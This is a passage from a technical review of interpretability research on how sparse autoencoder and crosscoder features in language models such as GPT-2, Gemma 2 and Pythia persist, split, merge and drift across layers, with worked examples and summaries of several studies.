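The averages here are 4 and 3, and the formula gives 76 / √(136 × 118), or 0.60.

The other three measures depend only on whether a feature fires. Balcells and colleagues count a feature as firing when its activation is at least 20% of its highest recorded value. If both features have a maximum of 10, the tea feature's activation of 1 on "coffee" does not count. The drinks feature then fires on four tokens and the tea feature on three. They fire together on two tokens, and at least one of them fires on five.

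- **Jaccard similarity** is the number of tokens on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does: 2/5 = 0.4.
- **Sufficiency** is the share of the earlier feature's firings on which the later feature also fires: 2/4 = 0.5.
- **Necessity** is the share of the later feature's firings on which the earlier feature also fires: 2/3 = 0.67.

Necessity and sufficiency are useful when a feature becomes narrower. If the later feature fires on a quarter of the earlier one's tokens and nowhere else, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is 0.25. For rare features with equally strong activations, the correlation would be about 0.5.

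Most features fire so rarely that even 10 million tokens provide little evidence about many pairs. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of the pairs fired together ten times or fewer. Balcells and colleagues repeated the calculation with 100 million tokens and found that the correlations changed by 0.0002 on average. But nearly all pairs have a correlation close to zero, so this average is a poor guide to how much the correlations changed for the few strongly correlated pairs.

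### How many features have a counterpart

A feature is "passed through" if its correlation with some feature in the next layer is at least 0.95. It "disappears" if no feature in the next layer correlates with it that strongly, and "appears" if no feature in the previous layer does. By this standard, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and the figure rises to 80% in the later layers.

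These shares depend heavily on the threshold. To choose it, one of the experimenters read the explanations of random pairs with a correlation near 0.5, judged whether their meanings were equivalent, and adjusted the threshold until it settled at about 0.95. At a threshold of 1, almost no feature would pass through. At 0.2 or lower, many features would have more than ten counterparts each.

A threshold of 0.95 is strict. If a later feature fires on nine tenths of its predecessor's tokens, equally strongly, and nowhere else, the correlation is about √0.9, or 0.949, so the earlier feature counts as having disappeared. Pairs well below the threshold can also be clearly related. Balcells and colleagues list one pair, with a correlation of 0.82, that links long number sequences at layer 8 to phone numbers at layer 9. Other pairs are puzzling, such as one at 0.71 that links the surname "Mul" to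 the city of Varanasi.

The explanations also introduce errors. One layer 3 feature was described as names followed by a country or position, but it actually detected the letters "aur", as did the layer 4 feature it correlated with at 0.998.

Features look more durable when they are matched by direction. Laptev and colleagues summarise the SAE Match results as showing that most residual-stream features stay relatively unchanged. For the same GPT-2 dictionaries, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports that 84% of layer 1 features have a match at layer 2 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, and that 60–70% do at later steps. A cosine similarity of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so these figures are compatible with high turnover at a correlation threshold of 0.95. Between layers 0 and 1, however, 86.8% of features have no match even at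 0.3.

A different calculation also suggests that separately trained dictionaries are only loosely connected. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) trained ordinary SAEs on eight models and used the feature scores at one layer to predict those at the next. A score is the value the encoder computes before the activation rule sets most values to zero. The best linear prediction explained only about 30% of the variance. This figure includes the scores of the many features that are inactive on a given token, so it is a rough guide to whether the active features have counterparts in the next layer.

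### A feature that lasts

Balcells and colleagues give one example of a feature that persists across many layers. Each row of the table shows the correlation between the feature in one layer and its counterpart in the next.

| Layer | Correlation with next layer | Automatic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | Panic and anxiety |
| 1 | 0.99 | Intense fear or alarm |
| 2 | 0.99 | The word "panic" |
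| 3 | 0.99 | Fear or distress |
| 4 | 0.98 | Urgency or crisis |
| 5 | 0.96 | The concept of panic |

The explanations vary far more than the activations, and the layer 2 explanation is probably the most accurate. The layer 0 dictionary describes the state before any layer has added to it, so a feature there can depend only on the token and its position. A layer 5 feature that fires in nearly the same places as the layer 0 feature is therefore most likely responding to the word "panic" rather than to fear in general.

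The chain is also compatible with high turnover. If every feature had a 50% chance of surviving each step, regardless of its history, about 1.6% would last six steps. A dictionary of 24,576 features would then contain nearly 400 chains as long as this one.

### Communities across layers

The result most relevant to neighbourhoods comes from a network that Balcells and colleagues built using the same measures. Each node is a feature, and links join features in adjacent layers. In one version, a link requires a Jaccard similarity above 0.1. They then used two standard algorithms, Louvain and Leiden, to search the network for communities, which are groups with many more links among their members than expected by chance.

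Two features in the same layer are never linked directly, so they can end up in the same community only through their links to other layers, for instance because both tend to fire with the same feature in the next layer. The algorithms also had no information about decoder directions.

Nevertheless, features from the same layer within a community were close in direction. The paper's main text shows three communities: one about the word "evidence", one about the word "special", and one about important moments. In these communities, the cosine similarity between features of the same layer was at least 0.75. By comparison, the nearest of 24,576 random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15.

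A community with several features at each of two layers is closer to evidence of neighbourhood persistence than a list of matched features is. It connects a close group in one layer to a close group in the other, roughly as one would expect if neighbours stayed together. A match follows only one feature and doesn't show where its neighbours end up.

This still does not measure neighbourhood overlap. Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.75 may not be nearest neighbours, because features outside the community may be closer. The links are not one-to-one, so two neighbours may both be linked to the same later feature. Closeness at both layers also need not mean that the model preserves an arrangement from one layer to the next. The co-activation results for Gemma 2 2B showed that features with similar uses tend to have similar directions within a single layer, so each layer could produce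 a close group separately from the same texts.

These three communities also cannot show how common such groups are, because Balcells and colleagues chose them as illustrations and did not report the cosine similarities in the rest. Many of the simpler communities are chains with one feature per layer, so they contain no neighbours. Another community, in the appendix, combines two concepts, the names "Allen" and "Adams". Estimating a rate would require computing the similarities in every community with several features per layer and comparing them with those of random pairs that fire about as often.

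### Splitting, merging and combining

In some communities, the neighbourhood also changes while its general subject stays the same. One layer 2 feature fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and two layers later the same community has a feature for evidence in court. In another community, a layer 5 feature fires on "special" in several contexts, while a layer 7 feature concentrates on "Special" in the title of a law enforcement official. Balcells and colleagues found features that specialise in mutually exclusive contexts, but did not count them and have no theory of how this specialisation happens.

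Specialisation can greatly reduce neighbourhood overlap. Suppose that, with k = 2, the nearest neighbours of a general evidence feature are the features for proof and testimony. Two layers later there are three evidence features, for courts, economics and science, all closer to one another than to proof or testimony. Whichever one is matched to the original feature, its two nearest neighbours are the other two, so the overlap is 0 even though proof and testimony have not moved.

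Larger dictionaries split features in much the same way, but the GPT-2 dictionaries are all the same size. If one region gains specialised features, fewer are left for other regions, unless some were previously unused.

Features can also combine. Balcells and colleagues looked for later features with exactly two earlier counterparts at a necessity or sufficiency of at least 0.999:

| Pattern | Earlier features | Later feature |
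|---|---|---|
| AND-like (necessity) | The Baltic region; place names, especially in Estonia | Estonia |
| AND-like (necessity) | Sheep and other animals; the word "Lamb" | Lamb |
| OR-like (sufficiency) | Organisations with "Life" in their name; MetLife Stadium and Half-Life | The word "Life" |

These patterns resemble logic gates but don't fully establish them. High necessity for both earlier features means that the Estonia feature almost never fires unless both of them do, but a true AND would also require it to fire whenever they fire together. High sufficiency means that either earlier "Life" feature is enough to predict the later one, but the later one could also fire without them.

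An OR-like combination can give two neighbours the same match, in which case neither counts towards the other's overlap. An AND-like combination adds a new feature. If it lies between existing ones, as feature D did in the earlier example, it can push one of them out of the neighbourhood.

Kaneko and colleagues describe similar changes in GPT-2 Large. A feature for speech splits into one for what someone said and one for who said it, some attribution features merge, and a feature for local syntax gradually loses its successor. A feature for praise such as "excellent performance" keeps a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. However, they trained these dictionaries so that each layer's features would predict those of the next, which raised the share of variance explained from 31% to 60%. Separately trained dictionaries may contain fewer chains this easy to follow.

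### Where features go when they disappear

A feature without a counterpart may still be present in the next layer's state if the next SAE fails to reconstruct it. Balcells and colleagues tested this on features that had a necessity below 0.4 with every feature in the next layer. Their method had three steps:

1. Find the tokens on which the vanished feature was active.
2. Compute the next SAE's reconstruction error at those tokens, which is the difference between the real state and the reconstruction.
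3. Measure how much of the error lies along the vanished feature's old decoder direction.

If the next SAE had merely missed the features, stronger activations should have come with larger errors in those features' directions. Balcells and colleagues saw no evidence of this. They suggest that the features no longer exist in the next layer, possibly because they have split or merged.

The result makes it unlikely that the next SAE failed to capture a direction that was still present, but the feature could have survived in other ways. It could have rotated, leaving no trace along its old direction. The next SAE could also reconstruct the same content with several other features, in which case the content would be in the reconstruction rather than the error. The feature would then be missing from the dictionary but still present in the model, and other features would have taken its place in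 the neighbourhood.

### From correlation to cause

To see how often correlation reflects a causal link, Balcells and colleagues sampled feature pairs from each layer to the next. For each of the four similarity measures, they divided the pairs into ten bands by similarity and sampled ten pairs per band. They then set the earlier feature in each pair to zero and measured the average change in the later one, adding back the SAE's reconstruction error so that it would not distort the result.

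The average effect rose with similarity for all four measures, least clearly for Jaccard. But the relationship was weak, and Balcells and colleagues advise reading their network as mainly correlational. Redundancy may be one reason the relationship was weak. If two earlier features can each activate a later one, as in the OR-like patterns, removing either has no effect while the other is active. Close neighbours with similar uses are probably especially likely to mask each other's influence in this way.

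Removing whole groups of features avoids part of this problem. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, removed such groups in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts about countries, translations and verbs. For each prompt, they selected the five most active features at every token and layer, and linked features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They then dropped features active on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated each connected group as a component.

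Some components corresponded to a concept, such as China, and others to a relation, such as a country's language. When Deng and colleagues switched off the China component and amplified the one for Nigeria, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". Such substitutions succeeded in 96% of cases for facts about countries, compared with 83% when they used only the most influential feature. Substituting one verb for another worked in 48% of cases.

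The components also differ in how many layers they span. Eight of the ten country components begin in the first layer, as do all the word and verb components. The China component continues through nearly the whole model, while the Nigeria component is concentrated in the early and middle layers. Relation components lie mostly in the last quarter to half of the model, so those groups could not have persisted from the start.

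A component is not necessarily a neighbourhood, though. If a prompt mentions China once, any two features that fire only on that token have a correlation of 1 across the prompt, whatever they represent elsewhere. This may explain why some components for "beautiful" contained features with explanations about Scotland, and why no feature in the components for Spain had an explanation that mentioned Spain. Deng and colleagues also chose the components partly by hand. The experiment shows that features spread over many layers can act together, but these features need not have similar directions within any layer.

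### Which features a topic activates at each depth

In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) tested whether texts on the same topic activate the same features in Gemma 2 2B. They used news articles in four categories: world news, sport, business, and science and technology. For each article and layer, they averaged the feature activations over all tokens, removed features that are common in general text, and kept the ten strongest. They then computed the Jaccard similarity between these sets of ten features for articles in the same category.

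Agreement rose from the early layers to a peak in the middle layers, then fell near the output, where the features depended more on the individual article. Even at the peak, the articles may not have shared most of their top features. For example, two articles that share five of their top ten features have a Jaccard similarity of 5/15, or 0.33.

Shared features are not necessarily specific to a topic either, so Shaheen and Mendelson also tried to detect texts from outside a domain. They recorded which features occurred in the top tens of texts from the domain and scored new texts by how familiar their features were. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random outside text as less typical than a random text from the domain (guessing gives 0.5). The average AUROC was 0.84 with features from single layers and 0.92 with pairs of features from adjacent layers.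 Sequences of three layers did no better than pairs.

A topic therefore activates a recognisable combination of features from one layer to the next. But the method worked much less well for finer distinctions. On user requests with 150 specific purposes, a version based on the probabilities of feature pairs in adjacent layers scored only 0.74 with Gemma 2 2B, because many different requests activated overlapping features. The pattern holds for broad subjects such as business news, but a neighbourhood of ten features usually covers a far narrower subject.

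## Training one dictionary on all layers

The methods described so far pair features after training. A single dictionary trained on all layers makes this unnecessary, because feature 500 is then the same feature at every layer by definition.

There are two ways to build such a dictionary, and they differ in what counts as the same feature at different layers. A multi-layer SAE gives each feature one direction and uses it at every layer, so the direction identifies the feature. A crosscoder gives each feature one activation per token but a separate direction for each layer, so a feature is the same if it is active on the same text, even if its direction changes. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* and argue that letting the direction change is important.

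A multi-layer SAE gives each feature a single direction for all layers, so a feature has the same neighbours at every layer and measuring neighbourhood overlap would be pointless. It can only show whether that direction stays in use from layer to layer. A crosscoder gives each feature a separate direction at each layer, so it can show whether directions change, and therefore whether neighbours could separate.

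### One direction for every layer

The first approach was to give each feature the same direction at every layer. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this by learning one dictionary for all the layers of BERT, an early 12-layer language model from Google. To see where a feature was strong, they averaged its 1,000 largest activations at each layer. The resulting curves were smooth. Some features peaked early and faded gradually, while others built up slowly and peaked late. They concluded that a strong early feature continues to the end of the model with decreasing weight.

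The examples also show that a feature's meaning can change between layers while its direction stays fixed. At layer 0, one feature was most active on the word "left" in every sense, including the left hand and the left wing of a party. By layer 4, it was most active on "left" as the verb meaning departed, and its activation distinguished this verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%. Another feature responded to brackets and numbers more generally at layers 4 and 6, but to unit conversions, such as inches followed by centimetres in brackets, at layer 8. A group of directions could therefore remain close to each other while the relations between their meanings changed.

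Lawson, Farnik and colleagues built the first multi-layer SAE in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They trained it on the residual stream after every layer, treating each layer's state as a separate example. A token in Pythia-70m, which has six layers, thus provides six examples, and the SAE receives no information about which layer each one comes from. Each state activates 32 features. Most of the experiments used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

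For these models, the shared dictionary left 8–11% of the variance in the states unexplained. It performed comparably to separate SAEs for each layer in the cases where Lawson and colleagues trained both. The unexplained share was higher for Gemma 2 2B (21%) and Llama 3.2 3B (30%), so the results for those models describe less of what the states contain.

The researchers expected a feature to switch on at some layer for a given token and stay on at later layers, because the token's states at adjacent layers were relatively similar. They measured this over 10 million tokens using cosine similarity, after subtracting each layer's average state. Without the subtraction, a large component common to all states would make any two layers look alike. Adjacent states were more similar in larger models.

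### Active at many layers, but not for the same token

Their findings were more complicated. For each token, they calculated how each feature's total activation was distributed over the layers. The table gives an invented example for a drinks feature in a six-layer model.

| Token | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
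| chai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| kettle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The variance of the layer number measures how widely a feature's activation spreads across layers. It is 0.25 for "tea", 0 for "chai" and 0.25 for "kettle", an average of 0.17. Pooling the three tokens with equal weight gives a variance of 1.67, because the combined activations range from layer 1 to layer 5. If all the features in the dictionary together covered the six layers evenly, the total variance would be 2.92.

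Lawson and colleagues compared these quantities using two ratios:

$$R_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}, \qquad R_{\text{token}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}.$$

Here $L$ is the layer, $J$ the feature and $T$ the token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The first ratio compares the spread of a typical feature, pooled over tokens, with the spread of all features together. It is 0 if every feature is active at only one layer. The second compares a feature's spread on a single token with its spread over all tokens. It is 1 if the feature is active at the same range of layers on every token. The drinks feature has a pooled ratio of 1.67/2.92, or 57%, and a single-token ratio of 0.17/1.67, or 10%.

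The measured pooled ratios were 54–88%, and the single-token ratios were on the order of 1–10%. A typical feature is therefore active at only one or a few layers for any given token, but those layers vary from token to token, as in the table, so it is active at many layers over a large body of text. Heatmaps for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed a similar pattern, although Llama had more features that were active only at the first layer.

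The pooled ratio was generally higher in larger models, but another measure, the number of layers at which each feature was frequently active, did not rise with model size.

The single-token result also weakens Yun and colleagues' conclusion from their smooth curves. They selected the 1,000 largest activations separately at each layer, so neighbouring points on a curve may be based on different tokens. The drinks feature would also have a fairly smooth curve, although it never stays active for more than two layers.

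Features switch off quickly even though the states change little. One possible reason is that only 32 features can be active for each state, so a direction can remain in the stream while its feature drops out of the top 32 because a layer adds something stronger. Another possibility is that the directions change between layers, which Lawson and colleagues call representation drift and regard as a significant obstacle. If the direction for drinks turns between layers 2 and 3, a dictionary with fixed directions must use a different feature for the same content.

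In that case, the dictionary might contain several versions of the same feature, each for different layers. To look for them, Lawson and colleagues compared the cosine similarities between all pairs of features with those in two artificial dictionaries, one made of random directions and the other of noisy copies of random directions, with a similarity of about 0.5 between copies. The trained dictionaries had slightly more pairs of similar features than the random one but far fewer than the one with copies. Near-duplicates are therefore uncommon, although the test could easily miss versions of a feature that differ by 70 or 80 degrees.

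The same appendix reports that, in a shared dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour was 0.25, compared with about 0.09 for random directions. This is well above chance, but still an angle of about 76 degrees.

### The tuned-lens check

Requiring a fixed direction is strict, because layers might carry the same content in different coordinates. Lawson and colleagues relaxed this requirement with the tuned lens, an existing method that learns a linear map plus a constant offset for each layer. The map converts a layer's state into the final layer's coordinates, and is trained to bring the prediction from the converted state close to the model's final prediction. They applied the maps before the encoder and reversed them after the decoder. If drift were mainly this kind of coordinate change, features should then stay active across more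 layers on each token.

The results moved only slightly in that direction. The single-token ratio rose, but the pooled ratio fell to between 37% and 41%, so features were less spread across the layers overall. Part of the rise may reflect this fall, since the pooled variance is the denominator of the single-token ratio. Lawson and colleagues conclude that their findings remain qualitatively the same.

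The check makes it less likely that a simple change of coordinates explains the short activations, but it does not rule this out, because a map trained to predict the next word may not align content that matters little for that prediction. The check also covered only small Pythia models.

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses a single set of directions. A small network called a router selects one layer for each input, and the SAE reconstructs only that layer's state. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this produced over 4,000 interpretable features, while an ordinary TopK SAE at one layer produced just over 3,000. The design suits features that are strongest at different layers for different inputs. But it leaves out the other layers each time, so it cannot show whether a feature is still present there.

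### Letting the direction change

A crosscoder takes a token's states from all the layers at once. It computes one activation for each feature and uses it to reconstruct every layer:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x_\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$. Lindsey and colleagues train the crosscoder to minimise

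$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_{\ell} \lVert d^{\ell}_i \rVert,$$

where $d^{\ell}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$. These directions do not have a fixed length, and the length at each layer indicates how strong the feature is there. The penalty multiplies a feature's activation by the sum of its lengths over all layers, so training tends to shorten a direction at layers where it does little to improve the reconstruction.

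Suppose a crosscoder's tea feature has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) at layer 10 and (0.3, 0, 0.4) at layer 11. These vectors have lengths 1 and 0.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.36. With an activation of 5, the feature adds (3, 4, 0) to the layer 10 reconstruction and (1.5, 0, 2) to the layer 11 reconstruction. It is a single feature in the crosscoder, though at layer 11 it is half as strong and its direction has turned by 69 degrees. A multi-layer SAE would need two features to represent both directions.

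Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, which they interpret as evidence that the layers contain much redundant structure. However, at large training budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss as the SAEs.

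They then examined how feature strength changed with depth in a random sample of 50 features. Most peaked at one layer and were weaker on either side of it, with the decline sometimes sudden but often gradual. Many remained fairly strong at most or even all layers.

Feature directions were much more stable across layers than chance, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. Some features changed direction about as quickly as they faded, some kept nearly the same direction for as long as they were strong, and some lasted through the whole model while their direction changed rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues describe this work as preliminary. They show the drift in plots, including some of 36 randomly selected features, but do not give an average angle.

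To look for a mechanism, Lindsey and colleagues trained another crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP and on that MLP's output, with encoders that read only the residual stream. The features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, and in both. For the shared features, the correlation between the directions before the MLP and in its output was positive but fairly low on average, and varied widely. They suggest that MLPs relay many features along a different direction without otherwise transforming them.

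An MLP can turn a feature's direction because it adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose a feature represents tea, and an MLP adds a vector half as long as the feature's vector and at right angles to it. The combined direction is about 27 degrees from the old one. The information about tea survives, but a dictionary with fixed directions would only partly capture it.

### How many layers activate a crosscoder feature?

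Barez and colleagues say crosscoder features can capture patterns that are shared across layers or persist through them. The decoder lengths in the 18-layer model seem to support this. But the decoder shows only where a feature contributes to the reconstruction, not which layers activate it.

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured the two separately. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight consecutive middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Their functional coherence score is based on removing one layer at a time from the crosscoder's input. For feature $i$, it is

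$$c_i = \frac{\sum_{\ell} S^{\ell}_i}{\max_{\ell} S^{\ell}_i},$$

where $S^{\ell}_i$ is the average relative change in the feature's activation when the input from layer $\ell$ is set to zero. With eight layers, the score ranges from 1, if the activation depends on a single layer, to 8, if it depends equally on all of them. A feature whose activation falls by 80% without layer 12, by 40% without layer 11, by 40% without layer 13, and not at all without any other layer scores 1.6/0.8 = 2. Norm coherence uses the same formula with decoder lengths in place of $S^{\ell}_i$.

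In standard crosscoders, norm coherence averaged above 7, while functional coherence averaged about 2. A typical feature therefore contributed almost equally to the reconstruction of all eight layers, but Demou and colleagues conclude that only one or two layers effectively drove its activation.

They attribute this to the crosscoder's design. Each layer has independent weights, and the training loss does not penalise a feature for depending on a single layer. Their alternative, the fmxcoder, makes two changes:

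- **Factorised weights.** The encoder and decoder build each feature's weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared components, so changing one layer's weights also affects the others.
- **Layer masking.** During training, each layer's input is set to zero with a probability of 5%, but the fmxcoder must still reconstruct that layer. A feature that depends on one layer then fails whenever that layer is missing.

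In Pythia-410M, the two changes together roughly doubled functional coherence, to about 4, while factorisation alone left it at about 2. The table compares the dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The F1 score, averaged over six classification tasks, measures how well the single best feature identifies a class of text.

| Dictionary for Gemma 2 2B | Reconstruction error | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 1.58 | 64.8 |
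| Standard crosscoder | 3.29 | 51.2 |
| fmxcoder without masking | 2.03 | 81.9 |
| fmxcoder with masking | 2.07 | 73.0 |

Across the four models, fmxcoders had 25–50% lower reconstruction error than standard crosscoders, although on Gemma they still reconstructed less accurately than separate SAEs. The version without masking had the best F1 scores, so higher functional coherence does not explain why the features classified text better. These results come from one training run per variant.

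The difference also affects which features are available for studying meaning. In a masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the features with high functional coherence included one for US states and cities and another for words with negative associations. Those with low coherence responded to digits, closing brackets and fragments of words. GPT-4o mini classified 405 features of the standard crosscoder as semantic and 6,624 as surface patterns. For the masked fmxcoder, it classified 3,319 as semantic and 4,153 as surface patterns. Neighbourhoods in a standard crosscoder might therefore reveal more about surface patterns than about meaning, though Demou and colleagues caution that models like GPT-4o mini do not always distinguish the two reliably.

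Shi and colleagues also got poor results from a standard crosscoder, with only about 200 interpretable features. They warn that they had no official code to follow and that their activation threshold may have disadvantaged the crosscoder.

### What this changes about the 2024 results

These findings suggest that some of the drift measured in the 18-layer experiment could be something other than a single feature changing direction. A long decoder direction at layer 5 shows that the feature's activation helps predict the state at layer 5, but not that the crosscoder detects the feature there. If the crosscoder detects a feature for Estonia mainly at layer 12, the decoder direction at layer 5 may represent whatever usually comes before that feature, such as a mixture of the Baltic region and place names. The directions at the two layers would then differ because they represent different things.

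But a feature can have low functional coherence even when it is present in several layers. If eight layers contain the same information, an encoder can read it from one layer and ignore the rest. Masking raised functional coherence while hardly affecting the reconstruction error, which is some evidence of such redundancy. If the information had been available at only one layer, making a feature depend on several would probably have increased the error more.

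In the weakly causal crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues also tested, each feature's encoder reads one layer, and its decoder reconstructs that layer and all later ones. This avoids using later layers to detect an earlier feature, and they found it promising for tracing how features affect one another. Every feature in this version would have a functional coherence of 1, regardless of how many layers its information lasted.

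Differences between the two studies also limit the comparison. Lindsey and colleagues covered all 18 layers and penalised decoder length. Demou and colleagues covered eight middle layers and used BatchTopK, which applies the TopK rule across a batch of tokens, without a length penalty. Nobody appears to have measured functional coherence in the 18-layer crosscoder. The 2024 result is still good evidence that correlated information occurs along directions that change from layer to layer, but weaker evidence that one feature remains in use throughout.

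### Do neighbours drift together?

Drift breaks up a neighbourhood only if neighbours drift differently, since rotating the whole space would leave every neighbourhood intact. Suppose the features for tea and coffee are 20 degrees apart, and an MLP adds to each a vector half as long as the feature's own and perpendicular to both features. Each feature then turns by 27 degrees. If both receive the same addition, they end up 18 degrees apart, slightly closer than before. If the two additions are perpendicular, the features end up 41 degrees apart, and if the additions are opposite, 56 degrees. A plot of how far each feature turns would look the same in all three cases.

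The difference matters more over many layers. If the two features receive unrelated additions of this size at each of ten layers, their cosine similarity falls from 0.94 to about 0.10. In Gemma 2 2B, the nearest of 16,384 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.08, which is barely lower. If tea and coffee both received the same additions, they would stay close throughout.

A crosscoder makes it easy to test whether neighbourhoods persist across layers. Each feature is its own match at every layer, so its neighbourhood overlap between two layers is the share of its k nearest neighbours that are the same at both. The test would have to exclude features that are very weak at either layer, because their directions there mean little. An fmxcoder would be less suitable than a standard crosscoder, since building all the directions from shared components could itself make neighbours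 change together from layer to layer.

None of these studies makes the comparison. Lindsey and colleagues plot the drift of individual features, and Demou and colleagues score each feature separately. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 could be used for a first comparison, though only across four widely spaced layers.

The closest evidence comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The paper uses a weakly causal crosscoder with 10 million features and identifies ten that track the number of characters since the last line break. One is active at about 35–55 characters and another at about 45–65. The decoder directions of the ten features lie along a curve, with features for adjacent ranges close together.

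To see how this arrangement develops, Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the character count from the model's activations after each of layers 0 to 3, with one direction for each count from 1 to 150. With each successive layer, similarity between directions became more concentrated around nearby counts. Neighbouring counts therefore appear to remain neighbours while the angles between their directions grow.

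The model can also move such a family as a unit. The weights of one attention head rotate the curve for character count so that it lines up, with a small offset, with the curve for line width. The rotation happens in the space where the head compares tokens rather than in the residual stream, but this kind of shared movement preserves neighbourhoods.

Character counts are a favourable case, because they have a natural order and the model has to tell nearby values apart. Features for tea and coffee have no such order, so a later layer may not move them together. The comparison across layers also covered only four early layers and used classifier directions instead of crosscoder features.

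## How far neighbourhoods depend on the trained dictionary

The curve of character counts comes from a single crosscoder, and a second training run might have divided the same curve into different features. The same is true of every neighbourhood described so far. Researchers choose a random seed, a dictionary size and a training text, and each choice affects which features the dictionary contains. These choices can make persistence look weaker or stronger than it is in the model.

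### Two dictionaries for one layer

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

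Adding more seeds only slowly reduced the share of features unique to one SAE. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature it was matched with in another SAE, at a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. A dictionary can therefore lack an interpretable feature simply because of its seed.

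Dependence on the seed limits how closely the dictionaries of two layers can match. If a layer left its input unchanged, and the dictionaries trained before and after it depended on the seed as much as those for Llama, they would share only about 30% of their features. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the layer had replaced the other 70%. A match rate of 27% between two layers would be 90% of the attainable maximum. The natural baseline for comparing two layers is therefore the agreement between two seeds at one layer.

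Missing counterparts also limit neighbourhood overlap. If 30% of features have a counterpart in the other dictionary, and a feature's neighbours are no more likely than other features to have one, only about three of its ten neighbours can reappear. An overlap of 0.3 could then mean that every neighbour that could reappear did.

The ceiling varies a good deal. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used 96 SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2 small. For each feature, the researchers measured the share of other runs that had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This share averaged about 75%. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. The table gives their results for TopK dictionaries with 16,384 features.

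| Model | Layer | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 34% | 22% |
| GPT-2 small | 7 | 45% | 8% |
| GPT-2 small | 10 | 48% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 65% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 56% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 68% | 0.5% |

In GPT-2, the early dictionaries are the least reproducible, so matches would be rarer between early layers than between late ones even if every layer changed the states equally. In Gemma, unstable features are rare at all three depths, so the seed probably does not explain why Balagansky and colleagues found so few matches with the same meaning in Gemma's early layers.

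The same experiments show that, in GPT-2, stable features are much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer. Some of the apparent turnover between layers therefore comes from features that would not reappear even at their own layer if the dictionary were retrained.

Unstable features as a group occupy much the same dimensions in every run, even though the individual directions differ, so they are not pure noise. The researchers reproduced this in an artificial dataset with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features were confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed. A feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently.

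As with the curve for years, all the members of a neighbourhood can then change while the region they cover stays the same, and we would detect the persistence only by comparing the regions. Another remedy is to pool features from several seeds, remove duplicates and keep those that reappear most often. After brief further training, a dictionary built this way reconstructed GPT-2's states about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features.

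### One seed for all of Gemma Scope

Separately trained dictionaries normally have no built-in link, but those in Gemma Scope do. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They conclude that the positive results of SAE Match probably depend on this shared seed. Yan and colleagues also used Gemma Scope.

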